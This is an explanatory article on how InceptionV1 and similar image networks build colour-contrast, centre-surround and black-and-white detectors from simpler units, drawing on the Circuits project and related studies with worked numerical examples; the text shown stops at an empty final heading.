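# How vision networks build centre-surround, colour and high-low frequency detectors from simpler units, and where polysemantic neurons get in the way

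## How a vision network is built and how its units are studied

An image-recognition network is a program that learns from labelled photographs to name what a picture shows. Training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers agree with the labels. The result is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and interpretability researchers try to explain how it recognises images. Some work at the smallest scale, studying a single computing element at a time. They find out what pattern in an image makes the element respond, then examine the weights to see how that response arises from simpler elements nearer the pixels.

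The best-documented examples come from InceptionV1, a network that a Google-led team entered in a 2014 image-recognition competition. Its first layers respond to edges and patches of colour. A few layers later, some units respond to a colour set against different surroundings, to the absence of colour, or to fine texture next to blur. Units in still later layers detect the boundaries of objects. In many of these cases, the weights show fairly clearly how the later response arises from the earlier ones. It is harder to say whether anyone could understand a whole network this way, partly because many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

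### A convolutional layer

The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each layer takes in a stack of grids, called channels, and puts out another stack. In this literature, a neuron or unit usually means an output channel, which the layer computes with one fixed set of weights. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* describes this operation as sliding the same small kernel of weights across every neighbourhood of the input. Shifting the input therefore shifts the output, so a unit that responds to an edge in one corner responds to the same edge in any other.

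The activation of unit $j$ at position $(x,y)$ is

$$a_j(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_j+\sum_i\sum_{u,v} W_{u,v,i,j}\;a_i(x+u,\,y+v)\Big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the input channels, and $u$ and $v$ run over a small window of offsets, such as −1, 0 and 1 for a 3×3 window. The bias $b_j$ is a constant that makes the unit easier or harder to activate. Taking the maximum with zero is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and it sets negative totals to zero. The weights between one input channel and one output channel form a spatial grid. Activity at a given position excites the unit if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

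Suppose a unit has one input channel, brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 3×3 grid of weights with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Its bias is −0.5. For a patch with brightness 0.2 on the left and 0.9 on the right, the weighted sum is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.1, and adding the bias gives an activation of 1.6. For the mirror image of that patch, the sum is −2.1 and the total is −2.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. A uniform grey patch gives −0.5, which also becomes 0. The unit responds to a vertical edge with its bright side on the right, provided the contrast is strong enough to overcome the bias. A real unit past the first layer differs mainly in having dozens or hundreds of such grids, one for each input channel.

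### InceptionV1 and the Circuits project

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described the network under its competition name, GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers with weights and sorts images of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 categories. A ReLU follows every convolution. If layers are counted by the names later researchers gave them, the first five contain 1,056 units in total.

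| Layer | Units | Window of weights | Grid of positions | Widest patch of image behind one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 7 pixels |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 11 pixels |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 19 pixels |
| mixed3a | 256 | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 | 28×28 | 59 pixels |
| mixed3b | 480 | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 | 28×28 | 91 pixels |

The last column follows from the window sizes and two max-pooling steps, one after conv2d0 and one after conv2d2. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood and halves the resolution of the grid. Even at mixed3b, a unit's activation depends on well under half the width of the picture.

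Each of the two "mixed" layers has four parallel branches with different window sizes, whose outputs the network stacks together. Large windows require a lot of computation, so Szegedy and colleagues put a 1×1 convolution before them to reduce the number of channels. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, 192 incoming channels shrink to 16 before the 5×5 weights turn them into 32 units. This takes about 16,000 weights, while a direct connection would need about 154,000. It also makes the weights harder to interpret, because the connection runs through a narrow intermediate layer.

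In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed studying the insides of such a network the way a biologist studies cells. They worked at OpenAI, and the essay opened the Circuits project, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* that ran into 2021. The group went through the first five layers of InceptionV1 unit by unit. It chose these layers because they lie close to the pixels, their circuits are only a few layers deep, and a few people can get through a thousand units.

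The essay made three claims, which its authors called speculative. The first is that networks consist of features that people can understand. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, either as a single unit or as a direction, which is a weighted combination of units in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. A circuit is a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights between them. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

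The claim about circuits goes furthest beyond earlier work. Many researchers had reported units that seemed to respond to eyes or wheels. Olah and colleagues also claimed that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights." If that holds, a later feature's response is composed from identifiable earlier features in a definite arrangement. This can be checked, because someone who understands the arrangement should be able to predict what happens when the weights change.

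InceptionV1 is an old network, but researchers still study it. Gorton (2024) re-examined the same five layers with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied a similar method to later layers.

### What the first two layers supply

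Most units in conv2d0 are of two kinds. Colour-contrast units respond to one colour on one side and a roughly complementary colour on the other. The rest of the majority are Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle. *Filter Banks*, a chapter of an MIT computer-vision textbook, builds a Gabor filter by multiplying a wave by a Gaussian bump:

$$\psi(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\exp\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\cos(u_0x+v_0y)$$

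The wave sets the angle and spacing of the stripes through $u_0$ and $v_0$, and the bump confines the filter to a neighbourhood whose size depends on $\sigma$. InceptionV1's first-layer filters only approximate this shape and are messier than those of more recent networks. The Circuits group guessed that the training signal reached the early layers poorly, since the network predates techniques that make deep models easier to train.

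Gabor filters in this network and in others nearly always come in pairs, with one filter the negative of the other. This has to do with the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. As an edge slides across a Gabor filter, the weighted sum swings between positive and negative, and the opposite filter is active exactly where the ReLU sets the first filter's output to zero.

The next layer, conv2d1, combines these pairs. Its windows are 1×1, so each unit has a single weight for each conv2d0 channel and can only take a weighted sum of the channels. Some of these units, which researchers call complex Gabors after the complex cells of the visual cortex, have positive weights from several Gabor filters at similar angles, including opposite-sign pairs. If the edge unit from the worked example is paired with a unit that has the same bias and every weight negated, a later unit with weight 1 on each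 gets 1.6 + 0 from a patch that is bright on the right, 0 + 1.6 from its mirror image, and 0 from a flat patch. The later unit therefore responds to a vertical edge regardless of which side is bright. Adding filters whose stripes sit at slightly different offsets makes it insensitive to the edge's exact position too, and the max-pooling between the two layers probably helps.

Engineers had long built something similar by hand. *Filter Banks* describes squaring the outputs of two Gabor filters a quarter-wave apart and adding them to measure edge strength regardless of polarity. The chapter compares this to a two-layer convolutional network. InceptionV1 learned its version through training alone, using ReLUs instead of squaring.

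Olah and colleagues call this wiring pattern "unioning over cases". Earlier units separately detect several versions of a thing, and one later unit pools them. They found a much larger example deeper in the network, where separate pathways respond to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, then both excite units that respond to a head facing either way. This surprised them because a cruder detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout could have been enough.

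The complex Gabor would not work without the ReLU. In the example, the two first-layer outputs would then add up to −1 for every patch, because the positive and negative sums would cancel.

### Finding out what a unit responds to

Researchers can't tell what a mixed3b unit detects from its weights alone, because those weights connect it to hundreds of other units that also need explaining. They therefore start by looking at how the unit responds to images.

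Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction raises the unit's activation. Everything in the final picture is there because it made the unit respond more, so the method gives evidence about causes that a collection of photographs cannot. However, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) points out that optimisation generally produces a single extreme example, while real images also show what activates a unit weakly and moderately. One optimised image for a complex Gabor, for example, would contain an edge of one polarity and would not show that the other works equally well. To address this, *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) uses the simple and complex cells of early vision to motivate optimising a batch of images that must each drive the unit strongly while differing from one another as much as possible.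 Some researchers have more general doubts about how far these pictures reveal a unit's ordinary behaviour.

Researchers usually also look at dataset examples, which are real photographs sorted by how strongly they activate the unit. Tuning curves, borrowed from neuroscience, plot how the unit's activation changes with one property of the stimulus, such as its angle.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) shows how much work it takes to be sure what one unit detects. It examines mixed3b unit 379, which is active for only 11% of ImageNet photographs. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images or curves at an opposing angle, and the labels separated cleanly by activation level. When the researchers rotated images, the activity of each unit in the curve group peaked around its own preferred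 angle, and as one unit stopped responding, the next began to respond. Artificially drawn curves produced activations as high as 24 standard deviations above the average, although barely perceptible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations.

Unit 379's weak responses are harder to interpret. The authors weighted each case by the strength of its activation and attributed 55% of the unit's total activity to curves and imperfect curves. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and supported this with pictures showing which earlier features had driven the unit in particular photographs. These pictures often revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. The explanation is plausible, but the pictures are not fully independent evidence, because they scale each earlier feature by the unit's own weights, which already favour curves. It seems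 safe to conclude that strong activations of the unit indicate a curve, but somewhat less safe to conclude this about weak ones.

### Reading the weights

Once researchers have some idea of what the units in two neighbouring layers respond to, they can examine the grids of weights that connect them. Mixed3a contains early curve detectors and mixed3b contains better ones. Olah and colleagues took one of each at the same orientation and displayed the 5×5 grid of weights between them. The strong positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. At each point along the curve, an early detector that matches the local direction therefore excites the later unit. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. For a curve detector at a neighbouring orientation, the whole pattern is rotated to match.

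The grid in that example is already a product of some calculation, because those curve detectors sit behind one of the 1×1 bottlenecks. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, explain how to get past it. The bottleneck squeezes so much information into so few channels that its units are often polysemantic, and it is easier to skip them and compute the effective connection from the wider layer before. For the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, with bottleneck weights $B$ and 5×5 weights $W$, the effective weight from conv2d2 unit $i$ to mixed3a unit $j$ is

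$$E_{u,v,i,j}=\sum_{k=1}^{16} B_{i,k}\,W_{u,v,k,j}$$

These are expanded weights, and the same multiplication can be repeated across several layers. In practice, researchers compute them by replacing each nonlinear step in the network with its closest linear equivalent, then taking gradients.

The formula leaves out the ReLU between the layers. This often does little harm, but it can be badly misleading for a union over cases. In the edge example, the expanded weights from the pixels to the pooled unit are the original grid plus its negative, which sum to zero everywhere, even though the unit responds to edges.

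A single unit in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 6,400 expanded weights from mixed3a, 25 for each of 256 units. Researchers generally examine the largest weights and leave the many small ones unexamined. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges uncertainty about how much the small weights matter. A reading such as "a curve made of smaller curves" therefore describes only the main connections, and a separate test is needed to show how well they reproduce the unit's behaviour.

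### Sorting units into families

A flat list of a thousand units would be unmanageable, but many of them are variants of one another, with perhaps a dozen responding to the same pattern at different angles or in different colours. The Circuits group sorted all 1,056 into families of such variants and published the result as data files, one for each layer. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the survey, 85% of the filters in conv2d0 fall into two families, while those in mixed3b are spread across more than a dozen. About a quarter of the units in conv2d2 are line detectors.

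The group sorted units into families by judgement, using visualisations, dataset examples and weights. It acknowledged that the work was uneven, with some units receiving a whole article and others a few minutes. It suspected that some families were real groupings, but it described many as categories of convenience or said it had little confidence in them. Mixed3b in particular has many units that are hard to describe briefly because they seem partway towards detecting an animal's body part and still respond to much else. In 2020 the group estimated that it had covered about 80% of early vision, compared with roughly 3,000 of the 10,000 or so neurons it counted in the full network.

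For two families, there is evidence that the grouping is more than a convenient way to sort units. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) checked which of the parallel branches each family's units belong to. All 30 of the curve-related units in mixed3b are in its 5×5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 units. All nine of mixed3a's detectors of black-and-white versus colour are in that layer's 5×5 branch, which has 32 of its 256 units. If units were assigned to branches at random, the chance of this would be below one in 10²⁰ for the curve-related units and one in 10⁸ for the other family. The 5×5 branch's larger window is hard to credit as the whole explanation, because one would then expect some curve units in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a and some colour units in that of mixed3b, and Voss and colleagues found neither.

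## Colour-contrast and centre-surround detectors

InceptionV1 handles colour partly separately from shape, starting well before the colour units of mixed3a cluster in one branch. *Branch Specialization* applied singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of a retrained version of the network, to find the main pattern in which units connect to which. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, so the two kinds tend to feed different units in the next layer. A version trained to recognise places showed the same split. So did AlexNet, a 2012 network whose first two layers ran as separate halves on two processors. One half learned black-and-white Gabor filters and the other learned colour detectors, and this happened again when researchers retrained the network.

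### Colour contrast in the first three layers

A colour-contrast unit in conv2d0 takes the red, green and blue values in a 7×7 patch of pixels as its input. A unit that responds to blue on the left and yellow on the right has positive weights for blue and negative weights for red and green on the left, with the signs reversed on the right. If the two halves balance, a plain blue patch produces no response because the right half cancels the left. The unit's output maps where blue changes to yellow from left to right.

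The layer has many such units, which differ in colour and angle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that turning a colour-contrast unit by 180 degrees has the same effect as swapping its two colours. A full set with eight hues and eight angles would contain 32 different units, since each of the 64 combinations duplicates one other.

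Conv2d1 can only add these maps together. The Circuits group found that its colour-contrast units depend less on exactly where the colours meet. The mechanism is presumably the one that makes complex Gabors tolerant of position, but the group did not publish a colour example's weights in the same detail.

Conv2d2 has 3×3 windows, so it is the first layer that can combine the outputs of earlier units across neighbouring positions. It contains more colour-contrast units and the network's first colour centre-surround units, which respond to one colour in the middle of a patch and another around it.

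Colour-contrast units also help detect lines. Olah and colleagues show that a horizontal line detector is excited by units whose two colours lie above and below the line, and inhibited by units whose colours lie side by side. A horizontal line with different colours above and below it therefore produces a stronger response. The detector treats every pair of colours alike, so its response does not indicate which colours are present.

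Mixed3a and mixed3b, which follow conv2d2, together contain centre-surround units that cover larger areas of the image. Some of these units contrast a colour with the absence of colour, whereas earlier ones contrast two colours. Centre-surround units that differ only in hue appear as late as the seventh or eighth layer, although most of the network detects shapes and parts of objects well before then.

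### Centre, surround and opponent cells

The usual mathematical description of a centre-surround response is a difference of Gaussians, in which a wide bump is subtracted from a narrow one:

$$D(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_c^2}\exp\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Big)-\frac{k}{2\pi\sigma_s^2}\exp\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\Big),\qquad \sigma_c<\sigma_s$$

Here $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ set the widths of the centre and the surround, and $k$ the strength of the surround. Each bump has a total weight of 1 before scaling by $k$, so with $k=1$ the two cancel on a uniform patch. With $\sigma_c=1$ and $\sigma_s=2$ as well, the weights are positive out to a distance of about 1.9 from the middle and negative beyond it. The pattern stays the same when rotated, unlike a Gabor filter or a colour-contrast unit. Engineers used it for edge detection decades before networks learned anything similar,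 and neuroscientists use it to model cells in the retina.

The formula describes one signal, such as brightness. Colour involves at least two signals, and neuroscientists distinguish two ways of combining them. By the definitions in a Hanover College tutorial, one kind of cell, which researchers usually call single-opponent, responds to a colour in its centre and is inhibited by the opposite colour in its surround. A double-opponent cell compares the two colours in both places. Red excites it and green inhibits it in the centre, and these effects are reversed in the surround.

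Let $r_c$ and $g_c$ be the average amounts of red and green in the centre, and $r_s$ and $g_s$ the corresponding averages in the surround. An idealised single-opponent cell computes $r_c-g_s$, and an idealised double-opponent cell computes $(r_c-g_c)-(r_s-g_s)$. The table gives both values for some simple images, counting white as full red plus full green and ignoring blue.

| Image | Single-opponent | Double-opponent |
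|---|---|---|
| Red everywhere | 1 | 0 |
| Green everywhere | −1 | 0 |
| White everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| White spot on black | 1 | 0 |
| Red spot on green | 0 | 2 |

The single-opponent cell responds to plain red and also to a white spot, so its output is ambiguous. *Coding of color and form in the geniculostriate visual pathway* (Lennie and Movshon, 2005) describes this behaviour in the P cells that carry most of the detailed signal from a monkey's retina towards the cortex. These cells respond well to fine black-and-white patterns and respond best to colour when the pattern is coarse. Later stages have to compare several P cells to separate colour from detail. The double-opponent cell responds only to a difference in colour between centre and surround.

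Not all real cells follow these formulas. *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons* reports recordings from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Many double-opponent cells there responded to colour contrast as a weighted sum, but other neurons combined colour signals nonlinearly.

InceptionV1's colour centre-surround units look more like double-opponent than single-opponent units. Olah and colleagues describe them as detecting one hue in the centre and the opposing hue around it. In a single-opponent unit, the opposing colour in the surround could only reduce the response, so feature visualisation should leave it out. A surround filled with that colour therefore suggests that the colour excites the unit there. The visualisation does not show whether the unit also fails to respond to a uniform colour, which the definition of a double-opponent unit requires.

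### Two ways to wire a centre-surround unit

Earlier units can produce such a response in at least two ways. The more obvious is to take a single colour feature that tolerates small shifts in position and give it a positive weight in the centre and negative weights around it. This resembles a hand-built model from the Serre Lab at Brown University, which applies a centre-surround filter to the outputs of single-opponent units to produce double-opponent ones.

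The other, (b), uses oriented colour-contrast units placed in a ring. A red spot on a green background has red to the right of its left border, red below its top border, and so on around the spot. A later unit can detect the spot by combining the responses to these borders, without receiving direct information about the colour in the middle.

The following numbers are made up for illustration. For (a), the input is a unit with activation 1 wherever the image is red and 0 elsewhere. For (b), the inputs are four contrast units, each with activation 1 wherever a red–green border of its own orientation passes. The grids show the weights for the red unit in (a) and for the "red on the right" unit in (b):

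$$W_a=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\-1&8&-1\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad W_b=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&-1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The other three contrast units in (b) have the same grid, rotated to match their orientations. The bias is −4 in (a) and −1.5 in (b).

| Image patch | (a) weighted sum | (a) activation | (b) weighted sum | (b) activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red spot on green | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
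| Red everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green left column, red elsewhere | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vertical red stripe on green | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Green spot on red | −8 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The two units rank these patches almost identically, so their responses alone would not easily distinguish the units. However, the unit in (a) responds as strongly to a red spot on grey as to one on green, because its input only registers red. It would need a second input for green, with the signs reversed, to prefer a green surround. The unit in (b) has that preference because its inputs already compare the two colours.

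The weights differ much more clearly. In (a) they form one grid with a positive middle and a negative ring, while in (b) they form several grids, each positive on one side and negative on the other, that rotate from one input to the next. This difference only holds for weights between neighbouring layers. If each contrast unit in (b) subtracts the redness of one neighbouring position from the redness of the opposite one, the expanded weights on redness are 8 in the middle and −2 at each of the four positions two steps away, which makes (b) look like (a).

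### Which wiring the published weights support

The clearest published example is of type (b). Olah and colleagues show several green-purple contrast units, at different angles, feeding two kinds of centre-surround unit. One responds to green surrounded by purple and the other to purple surrounded by green. The pattern of excitation and inhibition rotates with the angle of the contrast unit, as expected if the units form a ring. The circuit thus combines inputs that each have a preferred direction into an output that is invariant to rotation. The published diagram does not number the units.

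The one numbered example, mixed3b unit 208, responds to black and white in the centre with colour around it. According to *Visualizing Weights*, its five strongest inputs from mixed3a are units that contrast black-and-white with colour on opposite sides, so this is again type (b) wiring. The expanded weights from conv2d2, one layer further back, show a simpler pattern, in which the unit responds to an absence of colour in the centre. The made-up example produces the same effect.

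Many later centre-surround units may not need either method, because they can inherit the response from earlier units. Olah and colleagues examined the connections between centre-surround units in one layer and those in the next. Each later unit receives excitation from the earlier unit with the same hue and tends to receive inhibition from units with slightly different hues, while the weights from units with very different hues are close to zero. In early layers, units with very different hues also inhibit, but by the later layers the network has already separated those hues and only has to tell similar colours apart. This would explain how centre-surround units can persist through so many layers while becoming more selective.

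Olah and colleagues gave no example of (a), but this is weak evidence that the network never uses it, since they chose their examples for clarity. They note that they selected hue-to-hue units with a straightforward circuit, and that some other units respond to a range such as yellow to red and have more complicated weights. A handful of selected circuits is not enough to tell what proportion of the centre-surround units use each method, or whether the first ones in conv2d2 work the same way as those in mixed3b.

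The evidence on individual colour units is also thin compared with the work on curves. *Curve Detectors* measured the distribution of unit 379's values before the ReLU across many photographs, which shows whether an inactive unit was strongly inhibited or just short of responding. The Circuits group published no comparable study of a colour centre-surround unit. Useful tests would include changing the hue of the centre and the surround separately, varying the size of the spot, showing the unit a uniform colour, and removing the contrast inputs to see how much of the response survives. Until someone runs such tests, this account of the wiring is a plausible interpretation of the largest weights in a few units.

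### Counting opponent units in trained networks

Other studies of colour coding measure the responses of every unit in a layer without examining how the weights produce them. The largest one covered here is *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020). It extends work by Lindsey and colleagues (2019), who found that a narrow second layer causes a network trained on greyscale images to develop centre-surround units in its early layers.

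The network begins with two convolutional layers that represent the retina. The second is a bottleneck with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 channels. Zero to four more convolutional layers represent the visual cortex, and two ordinary layers then sort the images, small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, into ten classes. Harris, Mihai and Hare report in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, an earlier workshop version of the study, that every filter is 9×9 and that all convolutional layers except the bottleneck have 32 channels.

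The team trained ten networks for each of the 30 combinations of bottleneck width and depth. They repeated this in seven other settings and trained three networks per combination on ImageNet, for a total of 2,490 networks.

The researchers classified each unit by comparing its responses with its response to a black image. A unit is colour-opponent if some uniform hues raise its response above this baseline and others lower it below. It is spatially opponent if the same is true of black-and-white gratings with different angles, spacings and offsets, so that some raise the response and others lower it. They called units that pass both tests double-opponent.

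With the narrowest bottleneck, nearly 100% of units in the bottleneck layer were colour-opponent, and the great majority were also spatially opponent. Most units in the next layer were non-opponent. As the bottleneck widened, the layers came to have similar proportions of opponent units. Most colour-opponent units were also spatially opponent, and the most common opposition was between green and magenta. In the workshop version, adding a layer shifted the whole pattern one layer later, so the arrangement seems to depend more on distance from the output than on distance from the image.

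The label "double-opponent" is broader in this study than in the definition above. The idealised single-opponent cell would pass both tests, because its response changes in opposite directions for plain red and plain green, and for bright and dark centres, but the idealised double-opponent cell would fail both, because its response to every uniform colour and every grey pattern is zero. Learned units are unlikely to balance so perfectly, and the researchers set no minimum response size, so even a slight imbalance would count. Their figures are good evidence that units compare colours and positions, but they don't show how many units are centre-surround, since an oriented colour edge detector could also pass.

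One of their examples shows why it matters to measure inhibition rather than identify these units from pictures alone. In a network with a four-channel bottleneck, an image of the input gradient made one unit look like a red-and-blue or magenta-and-cyan centre-surround detector. But its tuning curves showed that no hue or grating pushed it below baseline, so it was non-opponent, with a peak response to blue. The Circuits group had more evidence than such an image, including weights with clear signs.

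Control experiments help to explain where opponency comes from. Untrained networks with ordinary random weights showed no opponency, so training must produce it. When the researchers randomly shuffled the colour channels of the training images, almost all colour opponency disappeared while spatial opponency remained. Colour opponency was also weaker in networks trained to read house numbers, where colour helps little. The researchers also rotated every hue in the images by 90 degrees. The main opponent colours moved to the nearest extremes of the red, green and blue channels, which suggests that the image format partly determines them. A smaller group of units that preferred orange-red shifted by exactly 90 degrees, so their preference must come from the photographs.

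Earlier studies used different measures, so their counts are hard to compare. Harris and colleagues describe work by Rafegas and Vanrell (2018), who collected the image patches that most excited each unit and found units selective for two roughly opposite colours, typically red and cyan, blue and yellow, or magenta and green. Harris and colleagues object that a unit excited by two colours may respond to either, and that calling it opponent requires evidence of inhibition. In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk compared how units in the networks AlexNet and VGG responded to colour and greyscale versions of images, and counted a unit as colour-sensitive if its average activation changed significantly. Colour sensitivity was highest in the early layers and gave way to sensitivity to object classes in later ones.

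### Edges first or centres first

Harris and colleagues point out that ordinary convolutional networks learn these features in a different order from animals. In animals, centre-surround cells come first, in the retina and the relay station between the eye and the cortex, and most cells tuned to oriented edges come later, in the cortex. Convolutional networks usually have oriented edges in their earliest layers, as InceptionV1 does. Its first layer, conv2d0, could have learned colour centre-surround units straight from the pixels, because its 7×7 window is large enough for a small difference of Gaussians. It mostly learned oriented contrasts, and the centre-surround units appeared two layers later, at least some of them built from those contrasts.

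The retina detects colour contrast in a way closer to (a). Lennie and Movshon explain that, near the centre of gaze, the middle of a P cell's field is driven mainly by a single cone, the kind of receptor that responds to colour. If the surround draws on the neighbouring cones regardless of their type, the cell still compares colours without needing oriented colour detectors, because its centre has one type of cone and its surround has a mixture.

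The narrow bottleneck is one possible reason for the difference, since the optic nerve has far fewer fibres than the retina has receptors. InceptionV1 has no comparable restriction at that point, because conv2d1 has 64 channels, twice the widest bottleneck that Harris and colleagues tried. Their results on ImageNet are less clear. Opponency still increased with a narrow bottleneck but fell quickly as the bottleneck widened. The division of labour between layers appeared only partially, in the narrowest networks. Those networks reached only 5% to 20% accuracy, so it is uncertain whether a bottleneck would have the same effect in a network that recognises ImageNet photographs well.

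## Detectors of black-and-white versus colour

Colour-contrast units respond where one colour meets another, but some units in mixed3a, the network's fourth layer, respond to the absence of colour. The Circuits group calls one such unit's wiring quite simple, because almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour features in the previous layer. Colour in the unit's field therefore lowers its activation. The group roughly summarises the calculation as NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...).

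### How negative weights detect an absence

Leaving aside the window of positions, the unit's activation is

$$a=\max\Big(0,\;b-\sum_i w_i c_i\Big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the activation of colour unit $i$, which is never negative because of the ReLU, and $w_i$ is the size of the negative weight on it. Suppose there are two colour inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1 with a weight of −2. The table gives the activation for three made-up biases.

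| Input | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $b=0$ | $b=1$ | $b=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| One strong colour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two strong colours | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One faint colour | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Two faint colours | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With a bias of 1, the first three rows match the logical formula. The unit acts as a union over cases with the sign reversed, because one strong colour is enough to reduce its output to zero and the ReLU keeps it at zero when a second is added.

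With a bias of 0, the unit can never respond, because nothing in the sum is positive. With a bias of 3, one strong colour no longer stops the unit from responding, and it computes something closer to "not both colours". For inputs that are fully on or fully off, the formula holds only if the bias is above zero and no larger than the smallest weight in magnitude. The Circuits group based its summary on the signs of the weights and did not discuss the bias, so it's unclear how well the real unit meets this condition.

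The last two rows show cases where the logic is not exact. With a bias of 1, a faint colour halves the activation, which has no equivalent in a true-or-false formula. Two faint colours together silence the unit, although neither would do so alone. The activation depends on the total amount of colour. In the network, this total also covers a 5×5 window of positions, so a large pale area can reduce the activation as much as a small vivid spot.

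### Where the excitation comes from

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to the input lowers the unit's activation. Their basic recipe is a negative weight on a unit that detects the thing, plus some positive input to be reduced. The positive input can come from the bias, but also from an average over the previous layer or from another feature.

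They found the last of these in a tiny network they trained to sort images by whether a green pixel was present. The output for "no green pixel" had a negative weight on a channel that responded to green and a positive weight on one that responded to red and blue. It detected the absence of green, but only in images that had other pixels to excite it.

This matters for the mixed3a unit because "almost all" allows a few large positive weights. If its excitation came from a texture detector, it would respond to a greyscale photograph of fur but not to a blank grey wall. A large enough positive bias would make it respond to both. Positive biases are common. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, for example, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) started several of AlexNet's layers with every bias at 1 so that the ReLUs would have positive inputs early in training,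 but this doesn't show what InceptionV1 learned.

### From two colours to colour against grey

Earlier units compare a colour with its near-complement, while many units from mixed3a on compare colour with the absence of colour. The second comparison takes more than one weighted sum and threshold. Apart from brightness, two numbers describe a colour: $p$, which is positive for blue and negative for yellow, and $q$, which is positive for red and negative for green. Every grey has $p=q=0$. A unit that takes a weighted sum of $p$ and $q$ and applies a threshold responds to everything on one side of a line. Grey is in the middle of the colours, so no single line can separate it from all of them.

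Four one-sided colour units can do it together. The blue unit's activation is $\max(0,p)$ and the yellow unit's is $\max(0,-p)$, which add up to $|p|$, and the red and green units likewise give $|q|$. A later unit with the same negative weight on all four has the activation

$$a=\max\big(0,\;b-w(|p|+|q|)\big)$$

The unit's response is highest at grey and falls towards every hue. If the red and green inputs were missing, the unit would respond to pure red as strongly as to grey. The colour inputs therefore have to cover every hue, and checking this requires more than the two or three largest weights.

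Even four inputs cover the hues unevenly. With $b=1$ and $w=2$, a blue at a distance of 0.3 from grey leaves an activation of 0.4, while a purple at the same distance, halfway between blue and red, leaves about 0.15. The unit therefore responds more strongly to some pale colours than to others that are equally far from grey.

The calculation works only if ReLUs have already made the colour signals one-sided. A single unit in conv2d0 can't do it, because its input is raw pixels, but the arithmetic would also work for a unit in conv2d1 or conv2d2. It is not known why these detectors first appear in mixed3a.

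### Why such units are easy to miss

Standard feature visualisation is poorly suited to these units, because the optimised image leaves out whatever inhibits them. A grey image could come from a unit that colour inhibits or from one that ignores colour. Hesse and colleagues recommend also searching for the image that minimises the unit's pre-ReLU value. For a black-and-white detector, that image should be full of colour.

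Some ways of counting colour units also miss black-and-white detectors. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, averaged the image patches that most excited each unit and scored the unit by how far the colours in the average departed from grey. Colour has a large effect on a black-and-white detector, but the detector would get a low score, as would a unit that colour doesn't affect.

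Hesse and colleagues call the inhibitory circuits reported in 2020 anecdotal, and looked for inhibition in many units at once. For each channel in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48×48 patch into a random corner of each image. In VGG19, random patches lowered the average activation only from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches chosen because they activated the channel least lowered it to 0.94. In ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, the average fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with random patches and to 0.03 with the least activating ones.

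Inhibition by particular patterns therefore seems to be common in trained image networks. Hesse and colleagues' examples involve closely related animals, such as a channel that supports "Border Collie" and is inhibited by parts of a Leonberger, another dog breed. They did not look at colour in early layers, so their results do not test whether the mixed3a unit works as described, though they make it more plausible.

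### Recognising greyscale photographs

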